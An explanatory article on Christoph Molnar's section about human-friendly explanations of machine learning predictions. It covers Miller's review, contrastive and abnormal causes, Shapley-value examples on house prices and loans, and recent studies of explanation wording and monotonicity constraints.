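# Christoph Molnar on human-friendly explanations of machine learning predictions

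## What Molnar's text covers and what it takes from Miller

A machine learning model is a program that learns patterns from past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. A bank might train one on old loans to predict whether an applicant will repay, and a property website might train one on past sales to predict what a house will sell for. Many of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. Researchers in interpretable machine learning, also called explainable AI, look for ways to work out why a model made a prediction and to explain it to the people concerned.

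*Interpretable Machine Learning*, by the statistician Christoph Molnar, is a widely used handbook. Molnar started it as a side project while working in clinical research, because he had expected to find plenty of guides to the subject but found only scattered papers and blog posts. He has since earned a doctorate at LMU Munich, with the dissertation *Model-agnostic interpretable machine learning* (2022), and now writes, teaches and consults. He intends the book mainly for practitioners, but also for students, teachers and researchers. Readers need some knowledge of machine learning and basic university maths to follow the theory.

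Most chapters of Molnar's book describe one method each, but *Human-friendly Explanations*, a short section in the introductory part, is about the people who receive the results. Molnar condenses University of Melbourne computer scientist Tim Miller's long review of social science research into seven properties that people look for in an explanation, and draws a practical consequence from each. In his summary, people like explanations that give one or two causes, preferably abnormal ones, and contrast what happened with a situation in which it would not have happened. Whether an explanation is good also depends heavily on who is explaining to whom.

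### The basic terms

Molnar takes from Miller the definition of an explanation as the answer to a why-question, such as "Why did the treatment not work on this patient?" or "Why did the bank reject my loan?" Most "how" questions can be rephrased as why-questions. Molnar covers only everyday questions and leaves out those that belong to general science or philosophy, such as why aliens have not contacted us. The word "explanation" refers to both the process of explaining and its product. The explainer can be a person or a machine, and the person who receives the explanation is called the explainee.

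The inputs to a model are its features, such as the size of a house or the income of a loan applicant. In *Interpretability*, the opening of a chapter in the second edition, Molnar reserves the word "explanation" for explanations of individual predictions, which are also called local explanations. According to his *Properties of Explanations*, an explanation usually relates the feature values of a case to the prediction in a form that people can understand. The event to explain is therefore the prediction. For example, "Your income was too low" gives a cause of the model's output, but low income may or may not cause people to fail to repay loans.

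Three methods for producing local explanations matter most here. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex model for cases similar to the one being explained, and reports the features that matter most in the simple model. Shapley values divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. If a model gives an applicant a 40% chance of repaying and gives the average applicant 70%, the Shapley values add up to minus 30 percentage points. Each feature's share is an average over the orders in which one could reveal the features. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the features that would change the prediction to a chosen outcome. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with 5,000 euros more in income. Dandl and Molnar give the everyday example that if I hadn't sipped the hot coffee, I wouldn't have burnt my tongue.

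In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the third edition, Molnar calls LIME and Shapley values attribution methods because both present a prediction as a sum of feature effects. Counterfactual explanations use only a subset of the features.

### Miller's review

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from social science venues and discussed a smaller set that he considered current and relevant. (2018 is the date of a revision. Molnar cites the 2017 preprint, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2019.) The literature comes from philosophy, cognitive psychology and social psychology, and Miller describes the experiments behind many of the theories.

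Miller complains that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user, which Miller and his colleagues, borrowing a phrase, call "the inmates running the asylum". The direct evidence is thin. In a small sample of papers, they found that researchers in explainable AI typically did not cite or build on social science work on explanation. This shows neglect more than harm, since a field can ignore psychology and still produce something useful. But the reliance on intuition is understandable. Molnar remarks in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* that the field generally lacks a ground truth to measure its methods against, so researchers lack the benchmarks they are used to elsewhere in machine learning.

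Miller limits the review to "everyday" explanations of why particular facts occurred, and excludes scientific explanations of general relationships. He reasons that users lose trust when they cannot understand something a system did, and seldom because they lack a general theory of it. He also does not broadly survey existing explanation methods, so readers should not expect him to evaluate LIME or Shapley values.

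Miller relies on an argument by de Graaf and Malle to apply research on how people explain things to each other to machines. They argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. That is plausible for a household robot but less obviously true of a number on a property website, and Molnar's examples are mostly of the second sort.

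Miller highlights four findings, which he thinks most people working in AI do not know:

1. Explanations are contrastive. People do not ask why an event happened. They ask why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. The rejected applicant's foil is an approved loan.
2. Explanations are selected, in a biased manner. People rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a number that may be infinite, and cognitive biases influence the choice.
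3. Probabilities probably don't matter. The title overstates the content a little, since Miller grants that truth and likelihood are important. His point is that citing a probability or a statistical relationship works less well than citing a cause, and that the likeliest explanation is not always the best one for a person. A statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a causal explanation of the generalisation comes with it.
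4. Explanations are social. They transfer knowledge as part of a conversation or interaction, and the explainer shapes them by what he or she believes the explainee already believes.

### From four findings to seven properties

| Molnar's property | What it means | Where it stands in Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | People want to know why this outcome occurred instead of another | First finding |
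| Selected | People expect one or two causes, not the full list | Second finding |
| Social | The right content depends on the audience and the setting | Fourth finding |
| Focused on the abnormal | Unlikely causes that occurred anyway make good explanations | Subsections on abnormality |
| Truthful | The explanation should also hold in other situations | Touched on in the third finding |
| Consistent with prior beliefs | People discount explanations that contradict what they believe | Not one of the four findings |
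| General and probable | A cause that accounts for many events is a good explanation | Not one of the four findings |

Molnar keeps three of the findings nearly intact, though each loses something. His version of the second finding leaves out the bias that Miller includes in it, and is mostly an instruction to be brief. His summary allows one or two causes, and his practical advice allows up to three. He discusses bias later, under prior beliefs, where he cites a 1998 article by Raymond Nickerson on confirmation bias. His version of the social finding is broader and vaguer than Miller's. Miller says the explainer has to estimate the explainee's beliefs, while Molnar tells the reader to pay attention to the target audience and to find a psychologist or sociologist to help.

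Abnormality is the topic that Molnar most clearly makes more prominent than Miller does. In Miller's contents list, it is the title of three subsections in the part on cognitive processes: one on how people imagine alternatives to what happened, one on how they select an explanation, and one on the consequences for AI. Miller also has subsections at that level on temporality, social norms, responsibility, and controllability and intent, but Molnar gives none of these a heading. His choice makes sense for his purpose, because a data scientist can count how rare a feature value is, while a feature such as floor area has no intentions. The omission of controllability might matter to a loan applicant, who may be able to change their income but not their age.

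The last three properties are closer to standards for judging an explanation than to steps in making one. Miller has a subsection on how people evaluate explanations, but he does not present this as a main finding.

Miller's finding on probabilities has no heading of its own in Molnar's list, though Molnar keeps parts of it. He says that abnormal causes take precedence over general ones, which fits Miller's remark that the most likely explanation is not always the best, and he reminds readers that people misjudge the probability of joint events. But he omits the warning against using statistics as explanations, and his phrase "general and probable" could even lead a reader to favor them. Suppose a bank writes to an applicant that people with similar incomes default more often than average. This statement is general and probably true, but by Miller's third finding it is a poor explanation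 because it describes a pattern without giving a reason for it. Anyone working from Molnar's list alone would do well to add Miller's warning about statistics.

Molnar himself added the practical consequences under each property, and they are the reason to read him alongside Miller. He supports them with examples, mostly about house prices and loans. Apart from Miller, he cites four works, one of them a machine learning paper, and he reports no experiments. Evidence for the properties therefore has to come from Miller and the studies he draws on, and evidence for the consequences has to come from other sources.

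### Who should ignore the advice

Before listing the properties of human-friendly explanations, Molnar says his advice applies when the person receiving the explanation is a lay person or has little time. He tells readers who need a complete causal attribution, covering every factor behind a prediction, to disregard the properties. He says this need probably arises when someone is debugging a model or is legally required to specify all the features that influenced a decision.

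This distinction also comes from Miller, who has a subsection titled "Causal Attribution is Not Causal Explanation". A causal attribution is a full account of the causes of an outcome. An explanation, in the sense both Miller and Molnar prefer, is given to a person and leaves out most of those causes. Molnar's example is a physician who asks why a drug did not work. The complete answer might include ten years of illness, eleven over-expressed genes and a body that breaks the drug down quickly. The explanation might be that this patient, unlike a similar patient who responded, has a combination of genes that makes the drug less effective.

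The exception matters for debugging. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar describes a model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it, even though asthma is a known risk factor. Doctors had treated the asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, but the model had no features that recorded this treatment. The researchers caught the mistake only because they were using an interpretable model. If they had seen only the top one or two reasons for each prediction, they could easily have missed the role of asthma because other features were stronger.

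The legal exception is harder to apply, because it can cover the lay readers Molnar has in mind. A rejected loan applicant is one such reader, and a law may still entitle them to the full list. Molnar does not say what to do then. A bank could send both, with the short explanation first, and that seems the most sensible way to apply his advice.

It is harder to say whether the advice applies to professionals who act on predictions. Molnar once had to produce reports explaining water supply forecasts to hydrologists and officials, who might have to issue drought plans based on them. Such readers may be short of time, in which case the advice would apply. But they also want to check the forecast against what they know, and two reasons give them less to check than ten. Molnar addresses this in the third edition by asking about goals and stakeholders. He distinguishes the people who build a system,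 operate it, make decisions with its outputs, audit it, are affected by its decisions or supply its data, and notes that they may need very different kinds of justification. He admits in a footnote that earlier editions had no chapter on goals.

### The text across the editions

*Human-friendly Explanations* is numbered 2.6, so this version predates the second edition of March 2022. The second edition's chapter on interpretability opens by referring readers to the section to learn what people see as a good explanation, so that edition kept it.

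For the third edition, Molnar shortened the introductory part by moving the short stories to the back of the book and the terminology to an appendix. In *Introduction*, he recommends the chapters Interpretability, Goals of Interpretability and Methods Overview to newcomers. The contents list of *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)*, last updated on 13 March 2025, has no chapter called "Human-friendly Explanations". This is weak evidence that the section was removed, because the list doesn't include subsections for the introductory chapters, and the published contents of *Interpretable Machine Learning (Second Edition)* also left the section out.

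The third edition's *References* still include the works Molnar cites in the section: Peter Lipton on contrastive explanation, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people simulate alternatives, Nickerson on confirmation bias, and Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who supplied an example about abnormal causes. They also include Miller's work, now cited as the 2019 journal article.

One idea from the section does appear in the third edition in a different form. In the older text, Molnar uses "Rashomon effect" to mean that various causes can explain the same event. The name comes from a Japanese film in which several accounts of a samurai's death contradict each other. In *Methods Overview*, he applies it to models. Several models may predict about equally well but call for different interpretations, which makes it unclear which one to interpret.

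## Choosing the comparison and the reasons to give

Anyone who follows Molnar's advice has to find the foil first, because which reasons count depends on the foil. Molnar cites the philosopher Peter Lipton on this point, and Miller quotes Lipton's condition for contrastive explanations in his review. Lipton wrote in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the case where the second did not happen.

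Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asks why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but does not explain why only Smith developed it. The same cause can also explain one contrast but not another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than last year, but not why India had one and an equally dry neighbour did not. A better explanation for that might be that the Indian government had failed to store food.

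### Finding the foil

People often leave the foil unstated. In an example from Miller, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that equally well. Most researchers Miller reviews think people are good at guessing the foil from language and tone. A web page can't detect tone, so whoever designs the explanation must either ask the user for the foil or choose a default.

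*Human-friendly Explanations* lists several possible comparisons for a house price website: the user's own house, another house on the site, or an average house in the neighbourhood. Miller suggests the normal case as a default. A system that diagnoses glaucoma, for instance, could compare the patient with typical people who do not have it. Lipton adds that the two cases should have largely similar histories, because otherwise we do not know where to begin. He thinks the second case is usually a stand-in for the first with a different outcome. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we mostly want to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy, and a similar person is the closest thing we can observe.

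It also helps to know what kind of contrast the user has in mind. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller reports, distinguish contrasts within one object, between two objects and between two times. A homeowner might ask why the website predicts 420,000 euros for their house rather than 390,000, why it predicts only 390,000 for the house next door, or why it predicted only 390,000 last year. The answer to the last question may have nothing to do with the house, because the company may have retrained the model since then.

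### Which differences count

Suppose the website uses this formula, in euros:

price = 50,000 + 2,000 × square metres + 15,000 × balconies + 40,000 if renovated

A renovated house of 150 m² with two balconies costs 420,000. The table compares it with four other houses and divides each price difference among the features.

| Comparison house | Its price | Gap | From size | From balconies | From renovation |
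|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrenovated, 100 m², one balcony | 265,000 | 155,000 | 100,000 | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| Renovated, 150 m², no balcony | 390,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Renovated, 135 m², two balconies | 390,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrenovated, 160 m², two balconies | 400,000 | 20,000 | −20,000 | 0 | 40,000 |

Size explains about two thirds of the price gap with the first house. Only the balconies explain the gap with the second, even though size accounts for 300,000 of the 420,000 euros in the formula. The third house costs the same as the second, but the explanation for the gap is different. The question "Why not 390,000?" therefore has no single answer until someone picks a particular house to compare with. This choice comes up again in the search for counterfactuals.

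Molnar writes that the best explanation highlights the greatest difference between the case at hand and the reference case. Miller reports a similar idea from Hesslow, who favoured the explanation that highlights the greatest number of differences. Taken literally, either rule can go badly wrong. If the comparison house is also 90 years older, age may be the most striking difference, but it is not in the formula, so it can't explain the prediction. Lipton's condition rules age out because it requires a cause. We also can't say whether 50 square metres is a greater difference than one balcony until both are in euros. Molnar's rule works if "greatest difference" means the greatest contribution to the gap between the two predictions.

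Even then, the last row of the table is hard to explain with a single reason. Renovation adds 40,000 euros and the smaller size takes away 20,000. "It costs more because it is renovated" is correct, but the effect of renovation is twice the 20,000-euro gap in price. Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when several differences work together or against each other, and Molnar does not discuss it. An honest short answer here has to say that the house costs more because it is renovated, although it is slightly smaller.

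### Cutting the list to three reasons or fewer

With three features there is little to cut, but a bank's model may have fifty, and Molnar allows at most three reasons. Comparing the case with a good foil shortens the list, because features with the same value in both cases can be left out.

One experiment in Miller's review suggests that people select in this way without instruction. Chin-Parker and Cantelon showed participants robots from different categories. They asked some to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots mentioned significantly more features, while those who explained concentrated on the features that distinguished the categories.

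Read and Marcus-Newhall tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Their participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and suffered from fatigue and nausea. One explanation was that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. Another was that she was pregnant, which accounts for all three problems. Participants preferred the pregnancy explanation. Lombrozo pointed out that if all four conditions are about equally common, three of them at once is far less likely than one, so participants might have been choosing the more likely explanation. In a similar experiment, she told some participants how common each disease was, and set the numbers so that the combination was more likely than the single disease. The preference for the single disease weakened but did not disappear. It weakened further when she stated the joint probability.

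These results support Molnar less directly than they seem to. Cheryl's doctor does not know which explanation is true and has to choose between rivals. In the house price model, size, balconies and renovation all affect the price, and the explainer has to decide which to leave out. So a preference for one disease over three does not show that people would rather hear about one true cause than three. The robot experiment is closer to Molnar's situation, but it concerns what people mention when they give an explanation, and people receiving one might want more.

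Some evidence suggests that the right number of reasons depends on the outcome. Leddo and colleagues asked people to rate possible causes of an action, such as Fred going to a restaurant. People rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than either half alone, although two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. For actions that failed, people considered a single cause the better explanation. This doesn't show that a rejected loan applicant needs only one reason, because the study was about people pursuing goals, and the applicant may not see a model's rejection as a failed action. Three reasons is a sensible rule of thumb, but these experiments don't establish it as a limit, and someone with four reasons of nearly equal weight can reasonably give all four.

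### Abnormal causes

Besides contrast and brevity, Molnar recommends looking for abnormal causes. In the classic experiment, by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about Mr Jones, who drove through a yellow light and died when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hit his car. In one version, Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view along the beach. In the other, he had taken his normal route but left a bit early. Participants were asked to imagine being his family and complete a sentence beginning "if only". Each group was more likely than the other to wish away the unusual detail in its own version, either the route or the early departure.

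Kahneman and Tversky noted, however, that participants did not simply undo the least probable event. When asked to sympathise with the truck driver's family instead, participants more often changed something the driver had done. Girotto and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly wished away a deliberate choice to stop at a bar on the way home, whether or not that was unusual. A data scientist who considers only how rare each feature value is will therefore miss part of what makes a cause stand out.

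*Human-friendly Explanations* illustrates abnormality with an exam example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Students pass automatically after their presentation unless the teacher decides to ask extra questions. The teacher questions a student who did not study and has a 10% chance of answering correctly, and the student fails. If the teacher questions 95 students in 100, Molnar's intuition is to blame the failure on not studying. If the teacher questions only 2 in 100, he thinks the better explanation is that the teacher asked questions.

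A calculation can show whether Shapley values agree with him. Assume that half of all students studied, that those who did have a 90% chance if the teacher questions them, and that the teacher picks students without knowing who studied. The prediction for our student is a 10% chance of passing. When the teacher questions 95% of students, the average chance is 52.5%, so there are 42.5 percentage points to divide between two features:

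- **Being questioned.** If we reveal this first, the chance falls from 52.5% to 50%, a drop of 2.5 points. If we already know that the student did not study, it falls from 14.5% to 10%, a drop of 4.5. The average is −3.5 points.
- **Not studying.** If we reveal this first, the chance falls from 52.5% to 14.5%, a drop of 38 points. If we already know that the teacher asked questions, it falls from 50% to 10%, a drop of 40. The average is −39 points.

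When the teacher questions only 2% of students, the average chance of passing is 99%. The same steps give −68.6 points for being questioned and −20.4 for not studying. The Shapley values match Molnar's intuition in both cases without a separate rule about abnormal causes, because the average already reflects how often the teacher asks questions. Almost no one in the second class is questioned, so being questioned sets this student apart from the average.

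The effect disappears with a different foil. Suppose the student asks, "Why did I fail when my friend, who also had to answer questions, passed?" If the friend had studied, the 80-point gap comes entirely from not studying, however rarely the teacher asks questions. Looking for abnormal causes therefore largely amounts to choosing the normal case as the foil. If the explainee has another foil in mind, a cause that is rare in the population may be irrelevant.

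This matters for Molnar's advice about balconies. He imagines an expensive house with two balconies, an unusual feature, and suggests that they may be the best explanation of the price even if an attribution method assigns them no more of it than the large size, the good neighbourhood or the recent renovation. In the formula above, the Shapley value of the balconies is 15,000 euros times the difference between two and the average number of balconies. That comes to 7,500 euros if the average is 1.5 and 28,500 euros if it is 0.1, so the value is already higher when balconies are rare. If the house is also 15 m² larger than average, its size adds 30,000 euros. Ranking the balconies above size because they are rare would then count their rarity twice.

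The balconies are still worth mentioning, because most people already know that larger houses cost more but may not have thought about balconies. Miller reports a similar point from Hilton and Slugoski about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Oxygen in the atmosphere was a necessary condition, but everyone knows it is there at every launch, so faulty seals are the better explanation. Molnar's advice is best used when the reasons contributed similar amounts. With room for up to three reasons, the website can name both the balconies and the size. But if the balconies contributed 3,000 euros and the size 60,000, leading with the balconies would mislead the reader, however unusual they are.

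### General causes and probabilities

Molnar notes that his preference for abnormal causes conflicts with his advice to give general ones. "The house is expensive because it is big" applies to many more houses than "because it has two balconies." He gives a general explanation only when nothing abnormal has happened.

Molnar proposes to measure generality by support, the number of cases to which an explanation applies divided by the total number of cases. If 400 of 1,000 houses are big and 20 have two balconies, the support is 40% for size and 2% for balconies. Ranking reasons by support would put abnormal causes last. It could also put empty reasons first. Every house has a roof, so a reason that cites the roof could have 100% support without explaining any difference in price. Support is useful only for choosing among reasons that already explain the contrast.

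Support also differs from the kind of generality in the experiment about Cheryl. Pregnancy was the more general explanation there because it accounted for three things about one person, regardless of how many other people it applied to. A rare cause can be general in this sense. If an unusual feature explains a high predicted price, a high predicted rent and a short predicted time to sale, the conflict Molnar describes mostly disappears.

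Miller illustrates his finding on probabilities with two cases. Oxygen was a known cause of the Challenger explosion and the seals were only a likely one, yet the seals explain it better. He also imagines a student who asks why they scored 50% on an exam. Hearing that most students scored around 50% will not satisfy them. Explaining why most students did so would be better, and explaining why this student did would be better still.

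When an explanation of a model's prediction gives only a statistic, a small change of wording can often make it give a cause. For example, "Houses of this size usually cost more than 350,000 euros" could become "The model adds 2,000 euros per square metre, and this house has 50 square metres more than yours", which applies to just as many houses.

### Tests with software agents and ships

Two papers from 2026 tested contrastive explanations on people. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation contains six items. Explaining why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's takes only two, that it had its own card and that it preferred using that one.

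Winikoff recruited participants online and analysed 104 of 161 responses. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each, and received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. For the robot, median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, it was 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were statistically significant. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation, and in two scenarios people who got full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none. Winikoff excluded 27 participants for giving inconsistent answers about trust, which is a reason for caution because trust was also one of the main outcomes.

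When participants saw contrastive and full explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios, the full one in two others, and neither clearly in the remaining two. Winikoff suspects that these mixed results were partly due to using the wrong foil, the alternative that the explanation compares against. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants who had not thought of throwing it would have had no reason to ask about that comparison. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

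In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built explanations for a system that steers ships away from collisions. The system compares its proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative. For each comparison, it shows only the objective on which the proposal has the greatest advantage, such as keeping a safer distance from another ship. This fits Molnar's advice to highlight the greatest difference between the things compared, with difference measured here by its effect on the decision.

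Four experienced deck officers each watched four traffic scenarios and decided whether to accept the manoeuvre. They rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that the explanations contained enough information for the decision. Their answers also suggested a higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Winikoff's participants had the same difficulty, since somebody else had chosen their foil too. With four people and no comparison group, the study cannot show that contrastive explanations improve supervision, and Jose and colleagues warn that novelty may have raised the ratings.

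### Questions without a foil

The philosopher Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, accepts that contrastive explanations are useful but denies that all explanations are contrastive. If a model is simple enough, a description of the whole model can answer the open question "Why did I get this prediction?" The house price formula, for example, fits on one line, and a reader can use it to work out the answer for any foil. Someone may also want to know only which inputs the model used. An applicant who finds that the bank entered the wrong income has learned what they needed without comparing themselves to anyone.

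This is a bigger problem for Miller, who presents explanations as contrastive in general, than for Molnar, who writes only that people "usually" ask for a contrast. Räz also objects to both that a foil narrows the question and may exclude what needs explaining. When a bank tells an applicant which changes would have led to approval, it treats the model as fixed. The applicant might have better reason to ask why the bank used this model, especially if a simpler one would have predicted repayment equally well and led to a different decision.

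## Fitting the explanation to the listener and keeping it true

An explainer needs to know more about the explainee than which foil they have in mind. Under the social property, *Human-friendly Explanations* gives two answers to why cryptocurrencies are worth so much. Molnar would tell a technical person that demand and price are high because people who want to secure their wealth like a decentralised ledger that no central entity controls. He would tell his grandmother that cryptocurrencies are a bit like computer gold, and that young people pay a lot for it just as people pay a lot for gold.

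The second answer is easier to follow, but it leaves out why anyone wants cryptocurrencies. If the grandmother asks why young people like computer gold, Molnar has to explain the ledger. Fitting an explanation to the listener therefore changes its content as well as its wording, and Molnar does not say how much an explainer may leave out.

### What the explainee already knows

Miller is more specific, following the psychologist Denis Hilton, who divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened, then tells someone else in a way that fills a gap in that person's knowledge. Hilton thinks the second stage follows the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation: say only what you believe and have evidence for, say as much as necessary and no more, be relevant, and be clear. An explainer should therefore leave out causes the listener already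 knows.

Slugoski and colleagues had participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explain the assault to someone else. The researchers told some participants that the listener already knew about George, and others that the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose causes that they thought the listener did not know. Similarly, on a house price website, a seller who paid for a renovation learns little from "because it is renovated", but a buyer might not have known about the renovation.

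Another experiment in Miller's review supports brevity better than the one about Cheryl's illnesses. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme. This effect disappeared in a later study in which participants were told that the facts had been selected at random. People seem to assume that whatever an explainer mentions is relevant, so padding weakens the reasons that matter. The experiment doesn't show that mentioning small but real causes also weakens them.

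Software can keep track of what a user knows. Cawsey developed a program called EDGE in the early 1990s that adapted its explanations to the user's estimated knowledge and level of expertise. It made these estimates partly by asking questions such as "Do you know X?" Cawsey tried it only informally on a few people. A website could adapt its explanations in a simpler way, by asking whether the visitor is buying or selling and recording what it has already explained.

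The listener also has to understand the features. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telecoms company and one about physical signs of smoking. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. For smoking, the second method replaced serum creatinine and a liver enzyme with age and weight.

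Sixty people compared pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They picked the one with more understandable features in 185 of 300 telecoms pairs and 200 of 300 smoking pairs. But when 59 others rated the explanations individually on a scale from 10 to 50, the average ratings differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. Nobody tested whether participants had understood the models.

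The choice between the two sets of features barely affected accuracy, but limiting the model to five features may have lowered it. Both smoking models had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for smokers and non-smokers) of about 75.5%, while a model with all 24 features reached 83%. A company could use all 24 features and mention only the understandable ones in its explanations, but it might then leave out the strongest reasons.

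### Explanations worded by language models

Language models can now turn a list of Shapley values into a paragraph for a lay reader. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five of them on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. Each model received the person's profile and the three features with the largest Shapley values. A separate language model extracted the claims in each paragraph about a feature's value, the direction of its effect and its rank, so the researchers could compare them with the input.

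| Language model | Value correct | Direction correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Errors in direction are the most worrying because they can lead people to believe that a strength is a weakness. In 86% of these errors, the language model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, having one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases because it associated longer experience with stability and commitment. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important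 feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

Checking the text against the Shapley values helps keep it accurate. In He and Martens (2026), *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a program did this for each explanation and reported any wrongly described features back to the language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of explanations containing errors fell from 30 in 100 to 3. But adding a step that asked for smoother prose made the rankings less accurate on four of the five datasets, so it is worth repeating the check after polishing the wording.

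Both studies compared the text with the Shapley values, not with the predictive model itself. If the Shapley values are misleading, a perfect score only means that the language model repeated them correctly.

### What people like and what an explanation must do

Molnar writes that people care less about an explanation's fidelity than about its selectivity, its contrast and its social aspect. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, he calls fidelity one of the most important properties and says that an explanation without it is useless for explaining the model. These claims are compatible because the first is about what people prefer and the second is about what an explanation has to do. Even in the older text, he advises being as truthful as possible. For example, if a website says that a second balcony raises the price of one house, this should also hold for other houses, or at least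 similar ones.

His argument that truth matters less is weaker. He points out that naming one or two causes of a stock market crash, which had millions, omits part of the truth. But an incomplete explanation can still be true, and some incomplete explanations are much better than others. In the earlier house price example, the renovated house of 150 m² costs 155,000 euros more than the unrenovated one of 100 m². Size and renovation account for 140,000 euros of this, and the extra balcony for the other 15,000. "It is larger and renovated" and "it has an extra balcony" are both true and short, but only the first explains most of the gap. The website can also show how much the explanation leaves out: "These two reasons account for 140,000 of the 155,000 euros."

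People may not like selective explanations as much as Molnar assumes. Miller describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues explained song recommendations to users, varying how correct and how complete the explanations were. Users liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. They found complete but partly incorrect explanations more worth the effort, though they trusted them less. The researchers wanted to help people debug the recommender, and Molnar exempts debugging from his advice. Still, the result supports offering a link to the full list of reasons.

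### When the model contradicts what people believe

Molnar's next property is consistency with the explainee's prior beliefs. Confirmation bias is the tendency, usually unintentional, to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that favour one's existing beliefs. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental health professionals and students made their own diagnosis, then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

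In Molnar's example, a model predicts lower prices for a few larger houses because of a complex interaction between features. This makes the model more accurate but contradicts the belief that larger houses cost more. He suggests a monotonicity constraint, which lets a feature move the prediction in only one direction, or a linear model, which already has this property. But the direction in a linear model may not be the expected one, because the model can give size or number of rooms a negative effect when the two rise together.

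Both remedies change the model and not just the explanation. Suppose houses of 150 m² in one area sell for 350,000 euros on average, and houses of 200 m² for 330,000 because they are expensive to heat. An unconstrained model can predict both averages, but a model that must not lower the price as size increases has to compromise. If there are nine smaller houses for every larger one and the model minimises squared error, it will predict 348,000 for both. That is 2,000 euros too low for the smaller houses and 18,000 too high for the larger ones. The average error is small, but the error is much larger for the houses that contradict the belief.

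Molnar expects that building in prior beliefs would "probably drastically compromise predictive performance", but the loss appears to be much smaller for credit models. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, with and without monotonicity constraints on five public datasets. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random one who repaid. The constraints reduced AUC by between about zero and 2.9%. A 2.9% loss would lower an AUC of 0.780 to about 0.757. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and greatest on smaller datasets with many constraints. Credit is probably a favourable case, since lenders have long experience of what makes a loan risky.

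In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar says that if the explanation for a forecast conflicts with domain knowledge, a decision maker might question the forecast and investigate. Such a conflict could reveal a simple bug, such as switched target classes. A conflict of this kind also exposed the fault in the pneumonia model, which rated asthma patients as lower risk because it had no data on their more aggressive treatment.

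If the researchers had constrained the model in advance so that asthma could only raise the predicted risk, the model would most likely have given asthma no effect, because asthma was associated with lower risk in the data. It would still have underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who didn't get the extra treatment, and the explanation would no longer have looked strange. It is safer to investigate a surprising effect first and add a constraint only if there is good reason to think the belief behind it is right.

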